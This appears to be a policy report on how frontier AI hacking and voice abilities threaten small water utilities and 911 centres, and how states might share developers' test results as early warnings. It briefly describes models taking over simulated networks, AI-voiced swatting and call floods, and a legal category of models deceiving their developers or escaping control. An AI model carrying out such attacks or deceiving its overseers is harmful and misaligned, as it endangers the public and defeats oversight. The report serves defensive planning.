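Faster attacks would be especially dangerous for a city like Saint Paul. It spotted intruders three days, including a weekend, before they tried to encrypt its servers, and used that time to hire experts, check its backups and cut off remote access. If an AI agent reduced those three days to three hours, the city would still have its offline backups but might lose many more systems before anyone decided to shut down the network. AISI's tests, in which models took over a simulated office network without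 human help, make this plausible. But the simulated network had no defenders, while Saint Paul's monitoring software detected its attackers early.

Swatting means reporting an invented violent emergency so that armed police rush to someone's address. In 2023 the news site Motherboard reported that a person known as Torswats was selling swatting calls made with a computer-generated voice. Such a voice hides the caller's own and lets them make many calls without tiring. Voice cloning imitates a particular person, and fraudsters have used it to fake calls from relatives in trouble. There appears to be no public record of a false 911 call in the cloned voice of a real resident or police officer, though the technology to make one is easy to obtain.

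In 2016 an 18-year-old in Arizona shared a web link that made iPhones dial 911 repeatedly, and one police department received more than 100 hang-up calls within minutes. AI could make each false call last longer. If a centre has four call takers who each need ten seconds to recognize and end a recorded call, together they can clear 24 calls a minute. If an AI caller answers questions convincingly and keeps each of them busy for two minutes, they can clear only two calls a minute, and real callers would wait behind the false ones. This remains a prediction, and the attacker would also need enough phone lines and a way around the telephone companies' blocking.

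### Which tests would help a call centre

Existing hacking tests are more useful to a 911 director than to a water operator, at least for ransomware, because the office computers in AISI's simulated networks are much more like those in a call centre than like a pump controller. If a new model succeeded much more often on such networks than earlier models had, that would be a good reason to install patches sooner and to separate dispatch from the rest of the city's network, as Fort Scott had done. A test against a named dispatch product would be more useful still, but no such test of a frontier model appears to be public.

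These hacking tests would not show whether a model could be used to call with fake voices or flood phone lines with calls, because neither attack requires breaking into anything. A model that fails every hacking test might still hold a convincing conversation with a call taker.

A better test would be an exercise in which trained call takers handle calls from a mix of actors and AI callers. It would measure how often they sent a crew to an invented emergency and how long each false call kept them busy. It should also count the real emergencies they doubted, since frightened callers can sound strange. A rule that delays help to one heart-attack patient could do more harm than several wasted trips. Testing a flood of calls would also require the centre's telephone company to take part, because the result depends as much on how calls are routed and blocked as on the model.

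A state could run both exercises now with tools already on sale. It would have to include voice-cloning products from specialist companies and models that anyone can download, because early test results from frontier developers would cover neither.

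## Could states and utilities act on an early warning?

If a state learned a month ahead that a new model could break into a particular device, its utilities would usually have time to disconnect the device but often not enough to repair it. No state appears to have received such a warning and measured what changed. The effect of a warning would depend on how quickly the supplier wrote a patch, when the utility could install it, and whether anyone was free to do the work.

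### A 30-day warning on the calendar

Suppose a developer plans to release a model on 31 March. On 1 March it tells the states and the affected suppliers that, in tests, the model broke into the server software that the imaginary town of 3,000 uses in its town hall and the PLC it uses at its treatment plant. Each supplier needs three weeks to write and check a patch. The town's contractor patches the office computers on the 10th of each month, but the plant stops its controllers for maintenance only on 15 May and 15 November.

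The town can also protect the PLC without a patch, by taking it off the internet or letting only one known computer connect to it. The contractor needs a week to set up this temporary protection. For comparison, we optimistically assume that without the warning, the suppliers and the town would learn of both flaws on the day of the release.

| Step | With 30 days' warning | Without it |
|---|---|---|
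| Contractor shields the PLC | 8 March, before the release | 7 April, 7 days after the release |
| Suppliers finish the patches | 22 March, before the release | 21 April, 21 days after |
| Contractor patches the server | 10 April, 10 days after | 10 May, 40 days after |
| Contractor patches the PLC | 15 May, 45 days after | 15 May, 45 days after |

The warning gets the server patched 30 days sooner, but still ten days after the release. The contractor could patch it by the release only by making a special visit in the last week of March, outside the town's monthly routine.

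For the PLC, the warning doesn't bring the repair forward, because the plant can't install the patch before 15 May in either case. If the supplier needed ten weeks instead of three, the patch would be ready on 10 May with the warning and on 9 June without it, so the warning would let the plant install it in May instead of November.

If a plant has two outages a year, there is about a one in six chance that one falls within the 30 days that the warning saves. About one plant in six would therefore install the patch six months earlier, and the other five would install it no sooner than they would have without the warning.

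Those five would have to rely on the shield. It should be in place by 22 March, because the patch can reveal the flaw to attackers, and it has to stay for 54 days, until 15 May. An operator who normally checks the plant from home every morning and evening would have to make 108 extra trips without the connection. Letting one known computer connect would avoid the trips, but the shield would fail if someone took over that computer.

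Other circumstances would change the result too:

| Circumstance | What 30 days' notice achieves |
|---|---|
| The patch and a repair date both come before the release | A full repair in time |
| The next repair date comes after the release | A temporary shield, then a repair |
| The manufacturer no longer supports the device | A shield until the utility replaces it |
| Attackers are already exploiting the flaw | A reason to hurry, but no head start |
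| The device is online with its factory password | Nothing, unless someone disconnects it |
| The notice names no product | General precautions only |

California's emergency services office (Cal OES) warned leaders in *Anthropic Claude Mythos*, a bulletin for public bodies, that gaps in their equipment records, patching, vendor oversight and response plans could become dangerous faster than before.

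### How fast attackers and repairs move

Attackers often exploit a flaw before its supplier has a patch, but the calendar doesn't allow for attacks before the release. Google's security researchers put the average time to exploit at 63 days in 2018, minus 1 day in 2024 and an estimated minus 7 days in 2025, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*. A negative number means that attacks began, on average, before a patch was available.

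This makes early notice to suppliers more valuable, since a utility that waits for a patch may act too late. But patching quickly can still help with some flaws. The average would also be minus 7 days if attackers exploited one flaw 30 days before its patch and another 16 days after, and installing the second patch quickly would have protected people. The measure leaves out flaws that attackers never used. It describes 2025, before Mythos, and most of the fall since 2018 had happened by 2024, so it cannot show the effect of the newest models.

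The attacks in these figures often hit equipment that a small utility might own. Google Cloud's *M-Trends 2026* (2026), an annual report on break-ins, describes groups that target routers and the virtual private networks staff use to connect from outside. These devices usually lack the monitoring software that runs on ordinary computers. If the town relies on one of them for protection, a flaw in the device could let attackers through.

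Organizations have meanwhile become slower to patch flaws. Verizon studied more than 13,000 organizations in 2025 and found that the median time to fully patch a flaw was 43 days, up from 32 a year earlier, CyberScoop reported. The organizations had fully fixed only 26 percent of the critical flaws that CISA lists as known to be exploited, down from 38 percent. These flaws were already public and dangerous, so better notice alone would not have gotten most of them fixed.

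At that median speed, the town would finish patching its server on 4 May, more than a month after the model's release. To finish in time, it would need 64 days' notice, including the supplier's three weeks. Verizon's figures cover many kinds of organizations, and nobody appears to have published comparable ones for industrial controllers, which probably take longer to patch.

One reason for the delay is the number of flaws. Quinlan reported that, according to Randy Rose of the Center for Internet Security, vendors and researchers disclosed about 4,274 in October 2025 and 17,060 in October 2026. Rose attributed the rise to more people and better AI tools looking for flaws, and said attackers could not practically exploit about 90 percent of those disclosed. If that share was the same in both years, the number they could exploit rose from roughly 430 a month to 1,700.

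An early warning could therefore help even if it saved no time, because a small team could use it to decide which of those 1,700 to fix first. But if several developers each sent a long list before every release, the team would have even more to sort through. Rose said most of the flaws are in products that governments buy or download, so towns depend on someone else for the patch and then have to track, test and install it.

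A 911 director who rushes to install an urgent patch overnight could cause the kind of outage the patch was meant to prevent. Experts at Rose's organization told governments to expect more maintenance downtime as the number of patches grows. In mid-November, operating mistakes, not attacks, caused a wave of outages at Microsoft and other large companies that cut off email for many government organizations. A similar outage could keep people from reading a state's warnings if the state sends them only by email.

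### Who would do the work

Most states have an office that could receive a warning. In the *2026 NASCIO-Deloitte Cybersecurity Study*, 88 percent of state security chiefs said they had an operations centre serving the whole state government, though some of these rely on outside firms. Only about a fifth said their states were fully or partly extending this protection to bodies outside state government, such as towns and infrastructure operators. A warning might therefore reach the state government within an hour but take weeks to reach a town's contractor, or never get there.

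The survey went out in late October 2025. The security chiefs of all 50 states, the District of Columbia and the US Virgin Islands answered, though one left some questions blank.

| Answer from state security chiefs | Earlier survey | 2026 survey |
|---|---|---|
| Not confident that information held by local government and public colleges is protected | 35% (2022) | 63% |
| Not confident of protection against AI-enabled attacks | 41% (2024) | 47% |
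| Extremely or very confident that their own state's information is protected | 48% (2022) | 22% |
| Staff have the skills they need | 47% (2024) | 22% |
| Budget cut in the past year | 0% (2024) | 16% |

The 63 percent figure reflects officials' doubts about data protection in local government and public higher education, though news reports have sometimes described it as doubt about their own agencies. Only 20 percent were "not very confident" about their own state's information. This suggests that state officials see the weakest defences in the places where most of the work of acting on a warning would have to happen.

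The 47 percent is about two dozen people. The survey began more than five months before Anthropic announced Mythos, so the figure can't measure their reaction to that model. The share of respondents who saw AI-enabled attacks as a major threat for the coming year fell from 71 percent in 2024 to 55 percent, while 78 percent named break-ins through suppliers and contractors. These answers are opinions about protecting information and don't measure how quickly a state could get a pump controller disconnected.

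The answers about skills and money probably better indicate whether states could act. They are also more discouraging, because a warning would add work for the same people. Staffing is thinner in local government, where 80 percent of respondents to a 2024 survey had fewer than five dedicated security employees, according to StateScoop's *Center for Internet Security launches AI cyber defense pilot* (2026).

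A state can take over some of that work. In the testimony New York submitted alongside Darby's, Ahern reported that the state scans 105,725 local government devices and systems for weaknesses an attacker could reach. If a warning concerned one brand of gateway, New York could search its scan records for the owners and telephone them. A state without such records would have to write to every town and rely on someone there knowing what the town had bought.

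In one 30-day period in 2025, New York's monitoring service found and dealt with 1,178 incidents on government computers, and only 40 of them needed a person. Letting software handle this routine work could free analysts to follow up on a warning, but someone usually has to visit the plant to repair a controller.

### What New York and Tennessee achieved

New York and Tennessee offer the best evidence that state help improves local security, although neither state was testing early warnings. Ransomware attacks reported to New York fell from 14 in 2023, when the state began investing in shared services, to none in the first four months of 2026. Ahern called this drop the strongest available evidence that such services are worth the investment.

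The fall is unlikely to be due to chance. If attacks had continued at 14 a year, about five would have been expected in those four months, and the chance of seeing none would have been about 1 percent. New York also made reporting compulsory during this period, which should have raised the count.

But something other than the state's services may have caused the fall. Ahern gave no figures for 2024 or 2025, so 2023 may have been an unusually bad year. He also gave none for other states, where ransomware may have fallen just as much. He praised federal operations against cybercriminal groups, and those operations could have reduced attacks everywhere. It is also unclear whether New York counts extortion over stolen data as ransomware when the criminals encrypt nothing. Comparing counties that had the services with similar counties that did not would be a much better test.

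Ahern did compare two counties, using the 2024 break-ins described earlier. In the monitored county, the monitoring service caught malicious software after an employee interacted with a fake government form, and the county recovered in 37 minutes. In the other, an attacker was operating inside the network by hand, and recovery took two days.

Ahern considers the two cases comparable, but an attacker at the keyboard may have spread much further before anyone noticed. The second county may also have had fewer staff or older computers. Ahern gave its recovery time as about 2,880 minutes, which is exactly two days, so it is probably an estimate. Even if the monitoring explains the whole difference, the comparison shows the value of detecting an intruder quickly, not of knowing about a model in advance.

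Tennessee measured preparation instead of attacks. Darby's testimony includes results for 208 organizations that completed a national self-assessment every year from 2023 to 2025. They scored themselves from 1 to 7 in each area:

| Area | Average in 2023 | Average in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Knowing their systems and risks | 3.12 | 3.83 |
| Protecting systems | 3.42 | 4.27 |
| Detecting attacks | 2.98 | 4.05 |
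| Responding | 3.40 | 4.13 |
| Recovering | 3.33 | 4.06 |

On this scale, an organization scores 3 if it has a written policy, 4 if it has partly documented its standards or procedures, and 5 if it is putting them into practice or has formally accepted the risk. The average organization therefore had better documents in 2025 but was not quite putting them into practice. Documents can still help when a warning arrives, since a town with an up-to-date equipment list can check in minutes whether it owns the affected product.

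The scores do not prove that Tennessee's programme caused the improvement. The organizations graded themselves, and those that took part three years running were probably among the most motivated. The state reported no comparison with similar organizations that received no help. The questions also changed in 2025, which the state thinks may have lowered some scores. Darby gave an overall improvement of 19.2 percent, smaller than the increase in any of the five areas, and did not explain the difference in her testimony.

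The measurement is now hard to repeat because, according to Ahern, the national self-assessment has ended. He asked Congress to restore it or provide an equivalent.

A drill would test the value of notice more directly. New York could choose a known flaw in a product its scans can detect, warn a random half of the local owners, count how many devices in each half were still exposed a week later, and then warn the other half. This would measure how many owners acted and how fast, without requiring any secret test results.

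### The loss of federal help

Small towns have relied on federal money and advice for much of the work a warning would require, and both have shrunk. By May, CISA had lost about a third of its staff in a year and had no Senate-confirmed director. Ahern told Congress that CISA had become noticeably less available to New York's agencies and local governments. If a warning named a product used in every state, all the states would ask CISA for help at once.

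MS-ISAC has charged for membership since it lost its federal funding at the end of September 2025. As a result, the share of security chiefs in NASCIO and Deloitte's survey who said their state turns to MS-ISAC during an incident fell from 57 percent in 2024 to 24 percent. States also could not use federal cybersecurity grants to buy memberships. Ahern asked Congress to lift that restriction because more than 20,000 bodies in New York alone are eligible for the grants, and most are small, rural or short of resources.

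Those grants come from the State and Local Cybersecurity Grant Program, which provided $1 billion nationwide, according to Axios. The program was close to expiring in May, when Congress was considering the PILLAR Act, a bill to renew it. StateScoop's *Anthropic launches 15m cyber defense program* listed the grants among the cancelled federal support that states were struggling to replace.

Tennessee received about $21 million over four rounds and gave nearly all of it to local governments. Much of that money pays for subscriptions to monitoring software, which Darby warned local governments would lose without continued funding. The state might then receive a precise warning but no longer be able to see which county's computers were under attack.

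In his May letter, Senator Schumer asked the Department of Homeland Security for a national plan by 1 July, MeriTalk reported. He wanted it to cover how repair instructions would reach the people who own and run the affected systems, and how vendors would get patches to them quickly. These arrangements would matter more to the imaginary town than the number of days' notice, because the town cannot use information that reaches only the state government.

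### What governments found when they used AI on their own systems

No American state appears to have published what a frontier model found in its systems. The most detailed public account is about the Canadian province of Alberta, which scanned 466 million lines of its own code in 20 hours, according to Anthropic's *Government of Alberta uses Claude to find and fix cybersecurity vulnerabilities* (2026). About 50 AI agents worked in parallel, first flagging known patterns and then citing the exact file and line for each problem. The province's team estimated that the review might otherwise have taken 6.5 years.

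Claude often wrote and tested the repairs too, and Alberta's engineers approved each one before it went into use. Some systems were so old that the team rebuilt them, in as little as four or five days. This suggests that a government can repair some software far faster than the 43-day median if it owns the code and employs people who can check the changes.

Anthropic sells the model and chose the example, and its account omits how many flaws the scan found, how many were serious, and how many remained. Most utilities also could not copy the method, because they rarely have the source code for the products they buy.

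Alberta began this work in 2025, using Anthropic's Opus and Sonnet models rather than Mythos. A state with a lot of old software could therefore start now and have fewer flaws left when the next model is released, even without a warning.

Tests on American federal systems produced more alarming but less detailed results. Finley (2026) reported in *Anthropic's Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says* that, according to a US official who spoke to the Associated Press, Mythos had found vulnerabilities in highly sensitive government systems within hours. Senator Mark Warner had gone further at a June hearing, saying that the tool "broke into almost all of our classified systems" within hours. The official said that finding the flaws that quickly did not mean the model could exploit them as quickly.

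If well-funded intelligence agencies missed flaws in their own systems, towns have probably missed many more. AI has made flaws easy to find, but not to repair. Neither account says how long it took to get from finding a flaw to having a working repair in place, which a state would need to know before deciding how much notice to ask for.

### The pilots and the bill

Several programmes now try to supply the missing hands and tools. None appears to have published results.

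| Effort | Intended users | Help | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texas water pilot | Water utilities | Security and AI services that companies volunteer | Announced by September 2026 |
| California's plan | State agencies, local governments, infrastructure providers | Using AI to detect and respond to attacks | Announced in August 2026 |
| Center for Internet Security and OpenAI pilot | State and local governments, infrastructure organizations | Using AI to find flaws, rank them and support repairs | Announced in September 2026 |
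| AI Cyber Defense Act | Operators of critical infrastructure | Free AI models and technical help | Introduced in Congress in September 2026 |

The Texas pilot, announced by the National Cyber Director's office, comes closest of these to addressing the problem of an old controller at a small plant. Its weakness is money, and Starks reported criticism that it has no significant budget and that companies take part voluntarily. Volunteers could help a utility disconnect exposed equipment once, but the utility also needs someone to call when a warning arrives two years later.

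California's plan covers more kinds of organization. Law360's *Calif. Unveils Novel AI Cyber Defense Plan For Critical Assets* calls it the first of its kind and says it is meant to prepare these organizations for incidents involving new AI technologies. The plan might therefore suit a 911 centre better than a pumping station, since AI tools can already monitor the centre's ordinary computers.

The pilot with OpenAI could produce the most useful evidence for other states because it covers every step from finding a flaw to fixing it. Its organizers want to learn whether AI helps small teams make better decisions and respond faster. To find out, they would need to record how long each participant took to repair or shield a flaw and compare those times with those of similar organizations outside the pilot. Counting the flaws found would not be enough, because participants might not fix them.

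Representative Gottheimer's bill, the AI Cyber Defense Act, comes closest to paying for repairs. It has sponsors from both parties and would cover fixing vulnerabilities as well as finding them, with technical help from CISA. If CISA has enough staff, that help may be more useful to a small utility than the free models.

The public descriptions of these four efforts include no promise of test results before a model's release. But the efforts would make such results more useful by giving a town someone who could act on them. The funding is small for that purpose. The bill would provide $100 million for the whole country over five years, while Florida alone has put $85 million of its own money into local cybersecurity over its last three funding rounds.

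## Who may see test results, and can they be shared safely?

None of the three state laws on frontier models guarantees a water utility any test results before a model's release. California, New York and Illinois require large developers to publish a summary of their risk assessments, but the summary can come out on the day of the release. Earlier warnings would probably do more good than harm if they named the equipment at risk and left out how to break into it.

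### What the state laws require

The statutes are California's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (SB 53, 2025), New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, and Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315). They share a template, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). All three cover models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations (a 1 followed by 26 zeros) and place the heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

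| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | Start of 2027; some duties from 2028 |
| Public by the day of release | Summary of catastrophic-risk assessments and their results | The same | The same, in machine-readable form |
| Confidential, usually every three months | Summary of risks from the developer's own use of its models | The same | The same |
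| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Who receives the reports | Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency; incident reports also go to the attorney general |
| Yearly outside audit | No | No | Yes, from 2028 |

The Illinois deadlines come from the engrossed bill, the version before final passage, so legislators may have changed them. In all three states, a developer must alert a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

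The public summary is the only one of these documents that a utility can count on seeing. Each law requires developers to publish it "before, or concurrently with" deployment, so a developer can comply by publishing it at the same moment it releases the model.

A staged release might give utilities more time. Under all three laws, a developer deploys a model when it makes the model available to a third party for use, unless the main purpose is to develop or evaluate the model. A developer that first gives a new model to selected companies would therefore seem to owe the public a summary at that point. Anthropic did roughly this in April, when it published a system card for Mythos Preview two months before it released a similar model to everyone. But a developer could describe its first partners as evaluators and publish the summary later.

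The summary may also contain little that a water operator can use. The laws require it to cover catastrophic risks, which they define by the threshold Ahern wants in federal law (more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage). An attack on the imaginary town's water would probably fall below that threshold. A cyberattack counts only if the model carries it out without meaningful human oversight, so an attack in which the model only helped a human hacker would be excluded. A developer could therefore comply without testing its model on a pump controller.

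Developers may also remove details to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They could lawfully remove, for example, the name of a vulnerable modem, which is what a utility most needs. California's law also does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a contract between a developer and a federal body. If a federal testing agreement counts as such a contract, a confidentiality term in it might keep some results out of the Californian summary.

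The confidential reports could reach a state before a model's release, because developers often use a model internally for some time first. These reports cover dangers from that internal use, such as a model getting around its developer's oversight, but not what criminals might do once they can use it. California and Illinois expressly let their offices forward incident reports to state agencies and the federal government, but that permission does not mention the internal-use summaries. New York's office may send both kinds of report to "other governmental entities", which seems to include a city waterworks. From January, a public utility in New York might therefore receive a report before a release, but only if the office chose to send it. A private water company could not, because it is not a governmental entity.

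### How Ahern described New York's law

Ahern told Congress in May that the RAISE Act requires large developers to test models' hacking abilities before deployment, report the use of their models in cyber operations against critical infrastructure, and report catastrophic events. The enacted text clearly supports only the claim about catastrophic events.

His description of the testing requirements is roughly right. A developer must publish and follow a framework that explains how it decides whether a model has dangerous capabilities, and must summarize the results. Automated cyberattacks are among the listed risks, so a developer could hardly ignore them, but the law does not prescribe a hacking test, and the developer chooses its own thresholds.

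The duty to report misuse is missing from the law's list of reportable incidents. The list covers:

- tampering with or theft of a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) that leads to death or injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk
- loss of control of a model that leads to death or injury
- a model that deceives its developer in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

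A criminal's use of a model to look for a way into a water plant fits none of these unless the attack causes catastrophic harm. If the Monterrey intrusion had happened in Albany while the law was in force, Anthropic would not have had to report it.

Ahern may have been relying on an older version of the RAISE Act. He said Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in June 2025, but that was when the legislature passed the first version. She signed that version in December 2025 and a rewritten one on 27 March 2026, eight weeks before the hearing, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The first version also required reports of incidents that gave "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm" (Willkie, 2025). That wording might have covered some attempted attacks on a water plant.

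Ahern asked Congress to harmonize a federal law with New York's RAISE Act. If Congress copied the act's text unchanged, the states would not get the misuse reports he wants.

### Proposals for stronger rules

A bill that State Senator Andrew Gounardes and Assemblymember Jordan Wright introduced in New York at the end of October comes closer to his request. StateScoop's *New York’s RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight* (2026) reports that the bill would require developers to report significant increases in a model's risk within 72 hours. If testers found that an unreleased model had become much better at hacking, the state might hear weeks before the model's release. The bill would cover companies that have spent more than $1 billion on frontier models over three years, including those with no public product yet.

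State-licensed independent examiners would also check the companies' safety practices and risk assessments. Ben Snyder of Encode AI, a group that campaigns for AI safety laws, told StateScoop that outsiders investigating the Hugging Face break-in had limited access to company information and only a few days for their review. Licensed examiners could help a state judge whether a developer's account of a model was complete. StateScoop's report mentions no duty for examiners to share what they learn with utilities.

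The bill's other powers may make it hard to pass. A state office could limit the computing power companies use for training, and the attorney general could ask a court to restrict a model's deployment in New York. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a Washington think tank's comparison of state and international rules, found that the most demanding state proposals had failed while modest ones became law. Legislators who mainly want early warnings might do better to propose the 72-hour reports in a separate bill.

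New York is also setting up a centre at Binghamton University to test AI systems independently, according to Slashdot's *New York Launches Nation's First State AI Testing Program* (2026), which summarized a Politico report. The centre could test models on the controllers and dispatch software that New York's towns own, and the state would probably be freer to share those results than a developer's. If the centre could test a model only after its public release, the findings would come too late for anyone to prepare beforehand, but they could still help a plant that repairs its controllers twice a year.

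On 22 November a bipartisan council of the National Governors Association published principles that propose a broader division of work. The federal government would handle national and international risks from the development of AI, while states would protect their residents and govern how people and organizations use it. The principles also call for independent safety reviews of advanced models and for developers to report serious security breaches and safety incidents (Stanciuc, 2026, *‘Humans must stay in control’*). Sharing test results would matter more under this division, because the federal government would oversee the testing while the states dealt with the attacks. Stanciuc mentions no arrangement for sending the results of the reviews to states.

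### Should federal law override the states?

The Trump administration wants a light-touch federal law that would replace many state AI rules. CSIS describes the attempts so far. In 2025, Congress considered a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws but dropped it. That December, the president ordered a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and outlined possible limits on federal funding for states with "onerous" AI laws. In March 2026, the White House asked Congress to pass a law overriding existing and future state rules.

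The R Street Institute's *Coalition Letter Urging Federal Preemption of Certain AI State Laws and Regulations* (2026) argues for a temporary federal override of certain state AI laws. It says that differing state rules raise costs, which companies pass on to customers and which small firms are least able to bear. It also objects that a few states could end up setting rules for the whole country. In its view, a pause would give Congress time to write a national framework while existing laws continued to apply.

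The letter was about AI laws in general, and its argument about small firms is weak when applied to these three laws because their heaviest duties start at $500 million in revenue. The cost of complying with different rules is also modest so far. Morrison Foerster's *States Build Regulatory Interoperability into Frontier AI Laws* (2026) explains that the three laws share most of their definitions and that each lets developers meet some duties by following an equivalent federal standard. The objection about democratic accountability is harder to answer. A voter in Ohio has no say over a New York law that could limit how a company trains a model that Ohioans use, and the proposed second RAISE Act would extend such limits much further.

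Ahern wants Congress to set minimum rules and let states go beyond them. He argues that states bear the consequences most directly, and that New York acted because the federal government was too slow. When Governor JB Pritzker signed the Illinois law, he similarly said Congress and the president had been "unwilling" to pass comparable legislation, the Daily Herald reported. CSIS adds that Congress can learn from state experiments before it writes a national law. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) calls mandatory transparency the right starting point, because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can.

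Utilities would lose little early warning if a federal law overrode the current state laws, which provide almost none. But an override could end the incident reports that state offices receive, and it would probably stop New York from adding the 72-hour reports on rising risk. A federal law that required developers to warn every state would help utilities more than any of the three state laws does now, since most of the country's small water systems are in other states.

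### What each kind of result reveals

"Test results" can mean anything from a score to a working method of attack, and the risk of sharing them depends on what they contain. The table also covers access to the model, which is often part of the same debate.

| What someone shares | Use to a defender | Use to a thief |
|---|---|---|
| A capability score, such as seven of ten simulated intrusions | A reason to patch sooner and practise manual operation | Very little, beyond which model to try |
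| A class of equipment at risk, such as one brand of modem | Enough to disconnect or shield it | A place to look, but no method |
| A specific flaw | Enough for the maker to write a patch | Much of the work of an attack |
| Access to the model | A way to search one's own systems | A way to search anyone's |

Developers already publish many capability scores, and there is little reason to keep the rest from states. For a small utility, a notice that names only the class of equipment at risk, such as a brand of modem, best balances usefulness and secrecy. The operator can unplug the modem without knowing what is wrong with it, while a thief who steals the notice still has to find the flaw. That protection weakens as models improve, because a thief with a good enough model might find the flaw in days. It also depends on the wording, since a notice that names the modem's login page reveals nearly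 as much as one that describes the flaw.

The maker needs the details of a flaw, but the town rarely does, because it cannot rewrite the modem's software. But if the maker has shut down or stopped supporting the product, a state's engineers might need the details to design a defense that works.

Access to a model is the most powerful of the four, but a developer can revoke it by closing the account of a user who misbehaves, whereas nobody can recall a leaked notice. Revoking access works only while the model stays on the developer's own computers, since a thief who copied its weights could keep using it.

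Warning plants before the release can reduce their exposure to attack if the warning does not leak. As a rough example, suppose 1,000 plants use the modem, and each takes ten days to disconnect it after hearing of the danger. If attackers and plants all learn of the danger on the day of the release, the plants are exposed for a combined 10,000 days. If a warning reaches 800 of them 30 days earlier and does not leak, those plants disconnect in time, and only the other 200 are exposed, for a combined 2,000 days.

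If criminals see the warning on the first day and can use it at once, the 800 plants are exposed for ten days each and the other 200 for 40 days each, or 16,000 days of exposure in total. On these figures, the warning is worth sending unless the chance of such a leak is above 57 percent. This estimate is cautious because criminals would need time to work out an attack from a brand name.

The 200 plants that never got the warning suffer all of the extra harm. If it had reached all 1,000, even an immediate leak would have left them no worse off than if no warning had been sent. Reaching every owner can therefore matter as much as preventing a leak.

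### How the harm from a leak depends on the product

The harm from a leak would depend partly on how easily an attacker could find the flaw. If the product is open-source, anyone who hears that it has a serious flaw can start searching the code at once. A controller's source code usually isn't public, which makes that search slower. But many website operators can install a fix within hours, while a water plant may have to rely on temporary protections for months. A leak about a controller could therefore do less damage in the first week than a leak about web software, but leave some plants in danger for far longer.

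Secrecy may not last long even without a leak. If researchers find a flaw with the help of AI, attackers with similar models may find it too. This is a reason to issue a public warning soon after the private one, especially for software that many people can examine.

Private warnings are also more practical when a product has fewer users. Nobody could privately warn the owner of every website that runs a popular program, but a warning about one brand of modem could go to a much smaller group, if someone knew who used it.

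A false alarm can also do more harm at a 911 centre than at a broadcaster. A broadcaster can limit access to its website for a day with little danger to anyone, but a 911 centre that cut off its dispatch software because of a rumour might delay an ambulance. The centre would therefore need to know whether the warning was genuine and which product it concerned.

### Channels for a warning

Developers can tell a product's supplier about a specific flaw without any new law. The supplier can write the patch and may know who bought the product. This helps a town only if the supplier still supports the device and has a current list of owners. Contractors often buy and install the equipment, so the supplier's records may list the contractor instead of the town. The developer could also set a date by which the supplier has to warn its customers, so that they learn of the flaw even if the patch is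 slow to arrive.

State officials with security clearances could hear the classified results that a supplier cannot, and some already receive federal briefings. Clearances alone are not enough, because an official who may not repeat a briefing cannot tell a town which equipment to unplug. Federal testers would have to supply an unclassified instruction with each classified finding. They could name the product without revealing how they discovered the weakness. Ahern also wants CISA to train and fund the states' fusion centres, which already have local contacts, to pass on such warnings.

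Narayan's Lawfare article *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (2026) proposes that states exchange developers' reports through a secure platform that financial regulators already use. The idea suits New York because the RAISE Act puts the state's AI office inside the Department of Financial Services and lets that office share reports with other government bodies.

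Three changes would make the platform more useful to utilities. First, emergency and security officials would need access, since California and Illinois send their reports to emergency agencies. Second, other states would have to keep the reports confidential themselves, because New York's public-records exemption for the reports it shares does not bind Ohio or Texas. Third, the platform would need hacking test results, because the RAISE Act's confidential reports cover incidents and risks from internal use. Even then, reports might go mostly from New York to other states, because neither California's nor Illinois's law lists other states among the bodies that may receive its reports.

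MS-ISAC could pass warnings on to counties and towns, and it can send one message to members in every state. It is part of a nonprofit, so New York's permission to share reports with governmental entities would not cover it. A state agency would have to write its own warning based on a report and send MS-ISAC the warning instead. MS-ISAC would also need members, and many small towns may not join unless Congress lets states use federal grants to pay for their membership. Private water companies would need another route, such as WaterISAC.

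States can fill some of the gaps themselves. Darby told Congress that Tennessee's security programme has reached more than 3,000 contacts at public bodies. A list like that is valuable only if someone keeps it current and checks that the people on it will answer. The warning to the imaginary town could be a few lines giving the name of the modem, instructions for disconnecting it, the deadline and a telephone number for help.
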